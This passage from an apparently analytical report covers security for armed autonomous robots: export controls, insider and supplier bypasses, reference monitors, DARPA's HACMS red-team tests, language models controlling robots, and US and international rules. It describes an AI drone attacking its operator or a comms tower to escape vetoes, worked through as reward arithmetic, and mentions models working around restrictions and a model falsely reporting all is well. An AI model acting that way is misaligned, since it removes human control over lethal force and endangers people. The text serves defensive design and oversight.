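That reply is now less convincing for small, remotely steered drones. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes videos in which separatists and an al-Qaeda affiliate in Mali dive explosive quadcopters into Russian vehicles. Hezbollah has attacked Israeli forces with fibre-optic drones that an analyst close to the group estimates cost $300 to $400 each. According to C4ISRNET's *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology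 has arrived in southern Lebanon* (2026), they appear to be made locally with 3D printers and available electronics. No licence for military robots would have stopped them. Chertoff's argument is stronger for larger weapons. Most of Hezbollah's drones are still based on Iranian models, according to The National Interest (2026), so outside supply evidently remains important even to a group that can build its own.

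The greater weakness is political, because export controls can restrain a careless exporter but not a government that wants an armed group to have the weapons. Iran does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and Russia can use its membership to block changes that need every member's agreement. Chertoff conceded that controls were an imperfect barrier and argued for combining several barriers, each of which makes the weapons harder for a group to get. This is reasonable as long as governments don't count on export controls to stop a government that is determined to arm the group.

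Under end-use checks, the buyer promises not to pass the weapon on, and after the sale the exporter's inspectors compare serial numbers with the delivery list. The inspectors need the buyer to let them in, and they can discover a diversion but not reverse it. The checks are useful mainly because the exporter can threaten to refuse future sales, which works only if it is willing to lose a customer.

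The United States is trying to sell arms faster. The Department of War's *Unifying Arms Transfer and Security Cooperation Enterprise* (2025) says the department has reduced regulatory barriers and is revising its policies so that designers prepare weapons for export from the start. A February 2026 executive order is also meant to streamline sales, though JD Supra's *New Executive Order, ‘Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy’* tells companies to expect evolving scrutiny of end-use monitoring and transfers to third parties. Planning for export early could improve anti-tamper protection, since GAO found that such protection costs more and works less well when engineers add it late. But faster sales also put more robots in foreign depots, where their security depends on the buyer's guards and storekeepers.

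## Limits that the robot's software, operators and suppliers cannot remove

Locks, keys and tamper sensors keep out people who have no right to use the robot. They don't restrain operators, technicians and suppliers, who have legitimate access, or the robot's own software, which has to aim the gun. Limits on these people and the software need to be in a part of the robot that none of them can change alone.

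### How people with access bypass limits

People often switch off a safeguard because it gets in the way of their work. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking because it could conflict with Uber's own software. The company relied on a safety driver to brake instead, but US investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone.

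Weapon crews can also approve an attack because they trust the machine too much. In March 2003 a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew, after the battery's software classified the plane as a missile. A British inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to trust the system. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 studies, describes this error and its opposite, in which people trust a machine so little that they constantly override it. Training crews to be more sceptical could therefore lead them to override a safeguard that was working properly.

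A software update can turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one without visibly changing the machine. In October 2015, for example, a Tesla update let cars the company had already sold steer themselves under the driver's supervision. On the patrol robot, a similar update could remove the step in which the operator selects the truck. Secure start-up would reject the update if an outsider had written it, but would accept it if the base had signed it without understanding what it changed.

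Insiders know the system and may have the equipment to command it. In early 2000 Vitek Boden, a former employee of the contractor that had installed a radio-controlled sewage system in Maroochy Shire, Australia, sent false commands to its pumping stations. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks and waterways. The pumping stations could not detect that he was no longer authorised. Cancelling people's keys on the day they leave deals with that problem, but it does not stop an insider who still has the job, so permission to fire should also need a second officer's signature.

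Suppliers can sell robots that they can still access remotely. *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a notice from the security research group AHA!, describes an undocumented remote-access service in the Go1, a consumer robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree. The service could give Unitree, or anyone else with the right key, complete control of the robot. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre documented the service, and SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reports that it activated once the robot detected an internet connection. According to ZME Science's *These robot dogs kept going viral on social media*, the two researchers did not say whether Unitree included it deliberately or through bad design.

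Nobody has produced evidence of a remote switch in the F-35, but the Go1 did have a hidden access service. The one key known to work has since been revoked, and AHA! encourages owners to remove the service as well. The Go1 is unarmed, but an army that mounted a gun on a similar commercial robot would also acquire any hidden service in it. Authenticating the army's own orders would not block the supplier's commands, which would arrive by another route.

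### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story of a drone's software causing it to attack its operator describes a test that never happened. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who worked on AI testing for the US Air Force, told the story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. The drone had been trained to destroy air-defence missile sites, but a human gave the final "go" or "no-go". The Society's summary, quoted in Willison (2023), described a simulated test in which the drone attacked the operator because the operator's vetoes were preventing it from destroying its targets. The trainers then penalised attacks on the operator, so the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the vetoes.

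The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and a spokesperson called the story "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation" (Demarest, 2023, *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*). The Society added a correction in which Hamilton said the Air Force had never run the experiment and did not need to, because the outcome was plausible (reposted in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*).

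The story is therefore not evidence of how often software behaves this way, or of whether a real drone's software could. For the events to happen, the drone's software would have to link the vetoes to a particular person or tower and be able to attack either one. Software that only outlines vehicles on a screen can't do that, but a system that plans whole missions might.

The story does illustrate how a badly chosen reward can lead software to get rid of a veto. Suppose training gives the software ten points for each site destroyed, and the operator vetoes three attacks in ten. The average score is seven points per site. If the drone may fire whenever it has received no veto, removing the operator raises the average to ten. The extra three points per site would outweigh a 50-point penalty for attacking the operator after 17 sites, and the penalty wouldn't apply to an attack on the tower.

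The result changes if the gun can fire only after a valid "go". Removing the operator or the tower then cuts the software's average score from seven points to zero, because no permission can arrive. This is a strong argument for treating silence as a "no". But the software could still raise its score by showing the operator misleading evidence to get more attacks approved.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes real cases in which AI models worked around restrictions in tests and in everyday use, with minimal real-world impact. None involved a weapon, but they are a better reason than Hamilton's story to keep a robot's limits beyond its software's control.

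### The reference monitor

Computer scientists worked out the main principles for such limits in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. The usual defences kept outsiders away from the machine, so they could not stop a malicious user who was allowed to log in. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks a list of what that user may do and blocks anything else.

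Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every request goes through it, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The report applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system was working on the user's behalf, so some requests went unchecked. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely. Testers had also broken into it several times, so it failed the first requirement as well.

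### A monitor for the patrol robot's gun

In the permission scheme described earlier, a small lock beside the gun closes one switch in the firing circuit and the operator's order closes the other. If that order passes through the robot's main computer, faulty software could close the second switch by itself while a permission is valid. A reference monitor removes this weakness by controlling the whole circuit. The AI software can only propose a shot:

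1. The AI software sends the monitor a proposal that includes the target's position and its label, such as "vehicle", along with the operator's signed order to engage that target.
2. The monitor checks the operator's signature, then checks the commander's permission, including its limits on time, place and type of target, as the lock did.
3. It reads the gun's direction from a sensor on the mount, and refuses if the gun points outside the permitted area.
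4. It checks the object's size with a radar or laser, and refuses if something labelled "vehicle" is only half a metre wide.
5. If every check succeeds, the monitor closes the circuit for one short burst, records the shot and opens the circuit again.

The first requirement means the main computer can send the monitor proposals but can't write to its memory. Changing the monitor's rules should require a visit to the robot and two officers' signatures. The second requirement is the easiest to violate by accident. During maintenance, a technician might add a connector that fires the gun directly, and anyone who found it could bypass every check.

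If the final decision depends on only eight yes-or-no results, engineers can test all 256 combinations in an afternoon. They also have to verify the code that produces each result, such as the signature check, but that code is short. They can't test the target-recognition software on every possible input, because a black-and-white picture with a million pixels and 256 shades of grey has 256<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible versions, a number about 2.4 million digits long.

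With this monitor in place, an operator has no command to switch off the checks. A contractor's update can change what the AI software proposes, but not the area where the gun may fire. Someone with hidden access to the main computer can send proposals, but the monitor rejects any that lack the operator's signature.

The company that makes the monitor could still hide features in it, which Anderson called "trap doors". He warned that an owner who leaves maintenance to the manufacturer cannot certify that there are none. He wanted cleared staff to write the security functions in a controlled environment, and he wanted the tools that turn their code into a working program to be checked. This would be too expensive for all of a robot's software but is realistic for a small monitor. The owner should also buy the monitor and the AI software from different companies, so that one dishonest supplier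 can't corrupt both.

The monitor adds another part that can fail. If its clock stops or its radar breaks, the gun won't fire when it's needed. A second monitor that could also close the circuit would reduce that risk, but it would give an attacker a second device to corrupt. For a robot inside a fence with armed guards nearby, a gun that sometimes fails to fire is more acceptable than one that is easier for an attacker to fire.

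### What the monitor cannot judge

A monitor can enforce only limits on things it can measure. It can confirm that the time is 02:15 and that the gun is pointing at a truck-sized object near the north fence, but not whether the truck belongs to an attacker or to a civilian who has taken a wrong turn. If the AI software has mislabelled a large tent as a vehicle, the tent will probably pass the monitor's size check too.

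Adding more rules to the monitor will not solve this. Cools and Maathuis report that attempts to turn rules of engagement and the laws of war into software have mostly failed, because the rules are too complex. They add that no practical method can imitate the judgment of whether an attack is proportionate, meaning whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A monitor that used a large AI model for such judgments would also fail the third requirement, because nobody could test it completely.

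The monitor also cannot verify that the operator examined the video before signing. It could refuse any signature that arrives within two seconds of the proposal, but a tired operator can wait two seconds without looking. If the commander enters the wrong coordinates, the monitor will enforce them as entered. Anderson acknowledged similar gaps, listing proof of users' identity, physical security, protected communications and properly working hardware as assumptions behind the reference monitor.

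The patrol robot can also hurt people without its gun. A monitor on the firing circuit cannot stop faulty software from driving the robot into a guard. The motors need their own monitor to enforce a speed limit and a boundary. Checking the robot's speed and position is simpler than checking a target.

### The HACMS experiments

Between 2012 and 2017 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested some of these principles on real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The programme used formal verification, in which engineers state precisely what a piece of software must do and prove mathematically that it does so, with a computer checking each step. Such a proof covers every possible input, including those that testing would miss.

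The programme's air team worked on a hobby quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. In *DARPA’s HACMS Program*, Fisher explains that only Boeing's engineers had access to the helicopter, so researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter first. The design and its results appear in Cofer, Gacek and colleagues' *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. It had four parts:

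1. The engineers wrote a precise model of the aircraft's software, including which components could communicate, and used tools to prove properties of it. One property was that the helicopter would not act on a message from a ground station that lacked the authority to send it.
2. They rewrote critical components in a programming language that rules out many common memory errors.
3. They ran the mission computer on seL4, a very small operating-system core with a proof that it keeps components separate except where the design connects them.
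4. A tool built the final software directly from the model, so that the aircraft would match what the engineers had analysed.

The core, seL4, does much the same job as Anderson's reference monitor. It let the engineers keep some software they did not trust, such as the quadcopter's camera program, which ran on ordinary Linux inside an isolated compartment. An attacker who broke into that compartment could control the camera but not the flight.

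An attack team tested the aircraft before and after the changes. Its members came from Draper, a research company, and AIS, which specialises in testing computer security (Aviation Today, *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research*, 2016). They received the design documents, models, analysis results and source code, far more than an armed group would normally have. Before the changes, they compromised the quadcopter easily, in several ways, and the helicopter within an hour. According to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025), Boeing's engineers had been confident that nobody could hack the helicopter.

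After the rebuild, the attackers spent six weeks trying to hack the helicopter and failed. DARPA then gave them control of the software compartment that ran the camera, and they could not break out of it. They failed again during a flight with two test pilots aboard, who noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

Two other flight tests were closer to circumvention. In one, an infected maintenance device plugged into the helicopter was meant to spread a virus and disable the camera. In the other, camera software corrupted by a simulated supplier was meant to reroute the helicopter into forbidden airspace. Cofer and colleagues report that the final version defeated both attacks.

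### What the proofs assumed

DARPA describes the HACMS results more strongly than the attack team did. The agency writes that nobody has ever hacked the system and that its mathematics guaranteed the attackers would stay in their compartment. In its final report, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, the attack team found the aircraft "resilient against most forms of attack", with no memory corruption and no escape from a compartment in the verified components it assessed.

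Six weeks of failed attacks would be weak evidence of security by themselves. Anderson pointed out that when expert attackers find nothing, the owner still doesn't know whether the system is secure, because a different team might have succeeded. The proofs are better evidence, but only for the properties they cover and only if their assumptions hold.

The assumption that matters most for a lethal robot is that every command from an authorised user is legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft. Cofer and colleagues assumed this because they thought it would be a mistake to restrict in advance what a lawful user might do with a military drone. They also wrote that there is no straightforward remedy if an attacker takes over an authorised user's identity. HACMS therefore protected the aircraft from outsiders and corrupted components, but not from its own operators. Limits on place and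 time, and a second signature, cover some of what HACMS deliberately left open.

The engineers also assumed that jamming was unavoidable, so they required only that a jammed aircraft switch to its lost-link behaviour. The helicopter's flight computer kept an unverified commercial operating system, which the team considered acceptable because the verified mission computer stood between it and the outside world. Most of the tool that assembled the final software was also unverified.

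The labor that proofs require was another limit. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that their original proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. At about two person-years per thousand lines, proving the 87,000 lines of the helicopter's original mission software would take nearly 200 person-years, but proving a 1,000-line monitor for a gun would take about two. Effort doesn't grow in exact proportion to length, and tools have improved since, but the comparison explains why it makes sense to prove the monitor first.

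### What followed HACMS

In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a large hacking conference, and invited people to attack it. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of the researchers behind seL4, reported that it withstood every attack. By April 2025 DARPA had also used the tools on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. These examples show that the method works on other vehicles but are not evidence about a gun's firing circuit.

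DARPA acknowledges that the methods require rare expertise and take a long time to learn, and that the tools are less polished than ordinary ones. Its PROVERS programme is developing tools that guide non-experts and reduce the work of repairing a proof after the software changes. Reducing repair work matters for robots because an army that updates its software every month can't wait a year for each new proof. Using a monitor that stays the same when the AI software changes avoids most of this work.

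A cheaper method is runtime monitoring, in which a program checks a drone's messages and behaviour against a set of rules during flight. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) presents it as more accessible than fully verified software. But the paper describes a kind of attack that threatens both the HACMS approach and runtime monitoring used alone. An owner who can afford both should therefore use both.

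### Language models that direct robots

HACMS dealt with software whose engineers could specify what each part should do. Some robots now take their instructions from large language models, which learn their behaviour from data, and nobody can specify what each part of such a model should do.

Language models are already capable enough for this to matter. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and set them ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised each task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

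The models were much better at navigation than at handling objects. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt without disturbing the package it had to leave alone. But the models got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none finished an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine. This clumsiness is little reassurance to an owner, because a patrol robot has to drive to a place and point a gun, which is closer to navigation than to handling dishes or laundry. The tests took place in simulation and involved no weapons, so they show what the models can do with a robot body but not how they would behave with a gun.

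How well a model can control a robot also depends heavily on how the two are connected. In July 2026 Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to move the joints themselves, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a separate controller trained to produce the movements. With this arrangement, designers can place a reference monitor between the model and the controller, where every command has to pass.

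Human approval may be a weaker safeguard when a model works quickly. In another test, Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4.7 operate a robot dog. On every task that at least one human team had managed the previous August, the model was at least ten times faster. A researcher only connected the laptop, entered the first instruction, and approved commands and moves to the next task. This was reasonable for an unarmed robot in a laboratory, but a person approving a rapid series of mostly harmless commands for an armed robot could easily approve a dangerous one without noticing.

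### Why the stop function must be outside the model

The simplest way to stop a robot run by a language model is to send the model a message telling it to stop. The model processes this message together with its task, its earlier instructions and its camera images. In most cases the robot will probably stop. But anything that confuses the model about its task, including misleading text on a sign, may also affect how it responds to the message. If the model has crashed, or runs on a supplier's server that has gone offline, the message has no effect.

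Testing can't rule out that an armed robot will fail to stop when ordered. If a model stops correctly in all of 3,000 tests, its failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. An army that sends 200 such robots five stop orders each a month would send 12,000 a year and, at that rate, see about 12 failures. The estimate applies only if real situations resemble the tests. An update to the model would make the old results unreliable, and the army would have to repeat the tests.

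A stop function outside the model avoids these problems. The stop order goes through its own receiver to monitors that open the gun and motor circuits, whatever the model is doing. The model has no connection that could close those circuits again, and the robot stays stopped until an authorised person releases it. The stop function has so few parts that engineers can test it completely. Some weapon rules require a way to deactivate the machine, and this stop function is much easier to demonstrate to an inspector than one that depends on the model.

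A stop order from outside the robot can still fail to arrive. A model that plans the robot's route could take it behind a hill that blocks the signal, either by mistake or because such routes scored better in training. The gun would still lock when its permission expired.

The commander also needs to know when the robot should be stopped. If the model writes the status reports, a mistaken model may report that nothing is wrong while the gun is pointing at the barracks. The monitor should send the guardhouse its own short report of where the gun is pointing, how many rounds the gun has fired and which of the model's proposals the monitor has refused. Ten refusals in a minute would be a good reason for the commander to stop the robot, even if all the model's messages looked normal.

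## What the rules require and how compliance is tested

A commander can rely on a gun monitor or a separate stop function only if someone required the contractor to build it and someone else tried to defeat it. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 contains the main security and review requirements for weapons with autonomous functions. It does not cover mines, unarmed robots, or munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided missiles. The last exclusion arguably also applies to an attack drone that its pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable all the way to the target.

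### From "loss of control" to "interfering"

Under the Department of Defense's 2012 version, designers had to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". That version used "loss of control" eleven times. In 2023 the department removed every instance and referred instead to "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system".

The new phrase also covers attacks such as jamming and spoofing, which interfere with a robot without giving anyone control of it, but it has less force. The 2012 version required designers to minimise loss of control itself. Under the 2023 version they must minimise "failures", which according to the glossary means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels. If insurgents took over the patrol robot and drove it out of the gate without firing, the 2012 wording would plainly cover the loss. Under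 the 2023 wording no unintended engagement would have occurred, so the loss would matter mainly as a risk that designers should have considered when deciding how much protection was "appropriate".

| Subject | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Minimise loss of control to them | Match protection to the harm their interference could do, and keep checking that the weapon resists it |
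| Limits on each attack | Time | Time, area and other limits the commander intended |
| Anti-tamper design | Appropriate to the possible consequences | The same |
| Cybersecurity | General protection of information | Repeated cyber tests, and the ability to survive an attack |
| Deactivation | Clear procedures for trained operators | The same, plus the ability to deactivate AI that behaves in unintended ways |
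| Correcting faults | No specific requirement | Evidence that the owner can reprogram the weapon quickly |

The Pentagon's general anti-tamper policy protects advanced technology, which leaves a gap that the anti-tamper clause partly fills. The clause bases protection on the harm that interference could cause, so a robot built from ordinary parts needs protection if it carries a machine gun.

The deactivation clause requires clear procedures for switching functions off, but it doesn't require the switch to work when the robot's software has failed. A contractor could satisfy the wording with a "stop" button that works by sending a message to that same software.

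Rapid reprogramming helps an owner repair a flaw before an armed group exploits it. It also gives outsiders and insiders an attractive route into the weapon, since whatever speeds up official updates may also speed up false ones. The requirement is safe only if updates must be signed and can't change certain limits.

### Senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon system generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

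At the first review, the officials verify that the design lets people exercise judgment, keeps attacks within the commander's limits, and has security measures that minimise failures. They also check the plans for testing the weapon against an enemy who fights back. At the second review, they verify that engineers have built the protections, that testers have assessed them, and that somebody will watch for later changes that could cause failures. Lawyers review the weapon both times.

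Four groups of weapons skip these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against equipment such as incoming missiles;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way, an exemption added in 2023;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers.

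The exemptions remove only the senior review. In semi-autonomous use, the patrol robot would still need cybersecurity, anti-tamper protection and realistic tests, but its own programme would normally decide whether it qualified for an exemption. The programme has to document that decision. A working group of officials can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when asked.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. Frequent updates make this rule hard to apply. If each monthly update enlarged the area where a robot may fire by 5 percent, no single update would look substantial, but the area would be about 80 percent larger after a year. Reviewers should compare each update with the version they approved rather than with the previous update.

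The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version of the waiver did not extend to the legal review. The 2023 version has no such exception, although another clause still requires a legal review of every weapon. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, an enacted US law requires the secretary of defense to notify congressional defence committees within 30 days of a waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. This requirement is a useful check on habitual waivers, but a weapon could be in combat for weeks before Congress learned of the waiver.

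Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. Lawfare cites a Congressional Research Service finding that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through one. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of rejected designs and their flaws would help an attacker. But the Pentagon could publish how many weapons it reviewed, rejected and exempted each year without revealing their designs or flaws.

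### The rewrite that NSPM-11 ordered

NSPM-11, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, set a September 3 deadline for updating the directive. The Pentagon had not published a new version by early December, so nobody outside the department can say what it will change.

The memorandum shows that the White House wants the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapt commercial and open-source technology. The White House also wants AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it orders rigorous security testing. Officials had 120 days to submit standard test methods, and the directive must now be reviewed every year. The memorandum is also to have a classified annex, so some details may stay secret.

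The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This resembles ultimate human control but, like the phrase "human in the loop", doesn't specify who has that ability. The memorandum presumably means authorised people, since it elsewhere calls for respect for the chain of command and for protection against tampering by adversaries and vendors. The new directive should state explicitly that authorised people must have this ability.

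In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, denies that the memorandum amounts to deregulation. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties and privacy law. Neither source establishes what will happen to the security clauses for weapons.

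### The case for speed

The administration argues that earlier rules slowed American forces while rivals fielded autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of robots. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, says the command is meant to address an acquisition system that can't keep pace with technology. Planners aim to start operating it by October 1, 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

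The argument for faster approval has considerable merit. While soldiers wait two more years for a robot, they have to do its dangerous work themselves. Speed also matters for security, because a known flaw stays open until officials approve the repair. In Ukraine, if officials took six months to approve a defence against the enemy's jammers, the enemy would already have replaced them.

But these reasons support approving repairs and small changes quickly much more than they support shortening the attack tests before a new robot first enters service. An army that builds robots faster will also have more of them to recall if they share a flaw. A sensible compromise would be to test the parts that control the weapon thoroughly at first, then quickly approve updates that don't change those parts.

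### Senator Gallego's questions

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried rewrite. Gallego (2026) saw a reason for adversaries to cause accidents with American weapons:

1. US forces depend on other countries for bases and for permission to fly over their territory.
2. If an American autonomous weapon killed local civilians or allied soldiers, the host country might withdraw that permission.
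3. An adversary who wants US forces to leave therefore gains from such an accident.
4. Hastily fielded weapons are easier to manipulate, so adversaries may deliberately trigger one.

The second step is plausible, since the stray drones that helped bring down Latvia's government belonged to a friendly country. The fourth step is a prediction, and Gallego offered no evidence that anyone had tried it. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the possibility, how it was balancing rapid adoption against the risk of manipulation, and whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory. He also asked about friendly fire, protection of civilians and the staff assigned to reduce harm.

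The senator wanted answers by June 26, but there appears to be no public reply. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as still disclosing little about how it applies the directive.

Gallego had foreign adversaries in mind, but an armed group that wants foreign troops to leave has the same motive. The group wouldn't need full control of a weapon, because a decoy that drew the weapon's fire onto a crowded market could be enough.

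### Two bills in Congress

A president or secretary can change a directive without Congress, whereas a law would bind both. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO bill, introduced on June 8, would turn much of the 2023 directive into law and add to it. Besides its rule on lost communications, the U.S. Senate text contains several provisions that bear on takeover and circumvention:

- A weapon may not widen its own limits on targets, area or time without explicit human authorisation.
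- Operators must be able to terminate and disable all of its functions.
- Guidance on testing must include an assessment by a team that tries to manipulate the weapon under realistic conditions.
- Testers must repeat cyber tests every quarter.
- The weapon must keep records of its target data, its decision logic and its operators' actions.
- The Pentagon's test office must collect reports of incidents, failures and unintended behaviour in one place.

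The bill would also tighten the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. The current exemption depends on how a weapon is *intended* to function. Schiff's version would exempt only weapons "without capability" to function autonomously, so a drone like the Altius would probably need senior review regardless of what its maker promised about operators.

However, the bill's wording could make this far too broad. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. Taken literally, this definition covers a robot that only outlines trucks on a screen for its operator, so almost no modern semi-autonomous weapon could use the exemption. Replacing "or" with "and" would fix the problem. Most of the bill's requirements apply only to weapons that use AI to find, recommend or engage targets. They would not cover a remotely steered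 robot without such software, even though an outsider could take it over too.

The Senate Armed Services Committee put a different set of rules in its 2027 defence bill. According to Liang, weapons would have to let operators supervise them, include ways to intervene or terminate, and have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. They would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind target selection. The bill would write the existing review process into law and set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so the committee evidently considers the safeguards compatible with rapid adoption.

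Near misses could be the most valuable part of that repository. If 20 robots rejected a forged order for every one that accepted it, a system that recorded only accidents would give investigators one case to study instead of 21. Crews will report near misses only if doing so doesn't damage their careers, which is why airlines and regulators often protect people who report honest mistakes.

A record of the weapon's logic can show why its software chose a truck as a target, but it may not show who gave the order. Schiff's bill comes closer to identifying that person by requiring records of operators' actions and secure logs before a weapon is fielded. The final law should require each record to include the order's digital signature, so that an owner accused of an attack can prove where the order came from.

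U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) is the draft that the committee finished on June 10 and reported to the full Senate on June 15, when it went onto the calendar for debate. It can become law only after both chambers agree on a text and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. The bill would also create a robotics command, and on November 30 Pentagon planners were still preparing for the possibility that Congress would not legislate for one, which suggests the bill had not become law by then. Negotiators often change or drop provisions at the last stage, so the safeguards in the June draft may not be in the final law.

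### Rules outside the United States

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. In 2019 its members adopted eleven guiding principles. Under principle (f), states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and data spoofing, and the risks of proliferation and acquisition by terrorist groups.

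The principle covers the right dangers but requires very little. It isn't legally binding, and a government can comply by considering the dangers without acting on them. It sets no test or minimum level of protection, and it gives nobody the right to inspect a weapon. Principle (g) adds that risk assessment and mitigation should be part of the design, testing and deployment of any weapon, but it also includes no way to check compliance.

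Later debate in Geneva has centred on how much human judgment an attack needs, rather than on whether the human is authorised. In September 2026 the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026) reported in *США та росія послабили правила для бойового ШІ* that a draft of the rules had dropped a requirement that a human check the target before a strike. UNN blamed the United States and Russia in its headline. If the final text has no such requirement, security against spoofing will matter more, since no person will be there to notice a decoy.

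On November 21, 2026, the governments agreed to start developing international rules, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The talks proceed by consensus, so a single government can block a strict provision. Security against armed groups may be among the easier subjects to agree on, because no government wants insurgents to seize its weapons. Inspection would be much harder to agree on, because armies will not willingly show rivals how they protect their command links.

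The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually cited as JSP 936, covers the ministry's use of AI generally, not just in weapons. It puts into practice the ministry's earlier ethical principles, which require, among other things, that AI systems be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. British policy on weapons calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in selecting and attacking targets, which is about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment".

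Because the two policies differ in scope, a system may fall under one but not the other. Headquarters software that recommends targets falls under JSP 936 if it uses AI, but not under Directive 3000.09, which excludes systems that are not weapons. CSIS wants the United States to close that gap. A gun that fires automatically when a simple heat sensor detects movement falls under the American directive, but a policy on AI might not cover it. An attacker can exploit either system, so an army needs security rules for both.

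### How testers look for weaknesses

Testers can check some requirements by inspection, such as whether a robot has a separate stop circuit. They have to attack the robot to find out whether an outsider could defeat its protections. The Pentagon's cyber tests of a weapon close to entering service usually have two parts. In a cooperative assessment, testers work with the programme's engineers to find as many flaws as possible. In an adversarial assessment, a team plays the enemy while ordinary crews try to complete a mission. The testers record what the attackers achieved, whether the crews noticed and how quickly they recovered.

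For the patrol robot, useful tests would include these:

| Question | Test | Result that should delay fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Does a captured robot endanger others? | Give the attackers one robot and a month to study it | A second robot obeys them |
| Can an insider widen the limits? | Give the attackers a technician's access | The gun can fire outside the fence |
| Does the stop function work? | Send a stop order after crashing the main computer | The robot can still move or fire |
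| Can investigators trust the records? | Have the attackers alter the logs | Nobody notices the change |

The directive calls for testers to check each update for new "operating states", such as patrolling, halted or ready to fire, and for new ways to move between them. A robot with five states has 20 possible changes from one to another. Testers can try all 20 after each update and would notice if a robot that had lost contact could now become ready to fire. But they can't test every picture the robot's recognition software might receive.

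The 2012 directive required tests of each new or revised operating state. The 2023 text requires them "as directed by" the Pentagon's test office. This lets the office concentrate on the changes that matter, but testing now depends on the office having enough staff to direct it.

### What the auditors found in 2018

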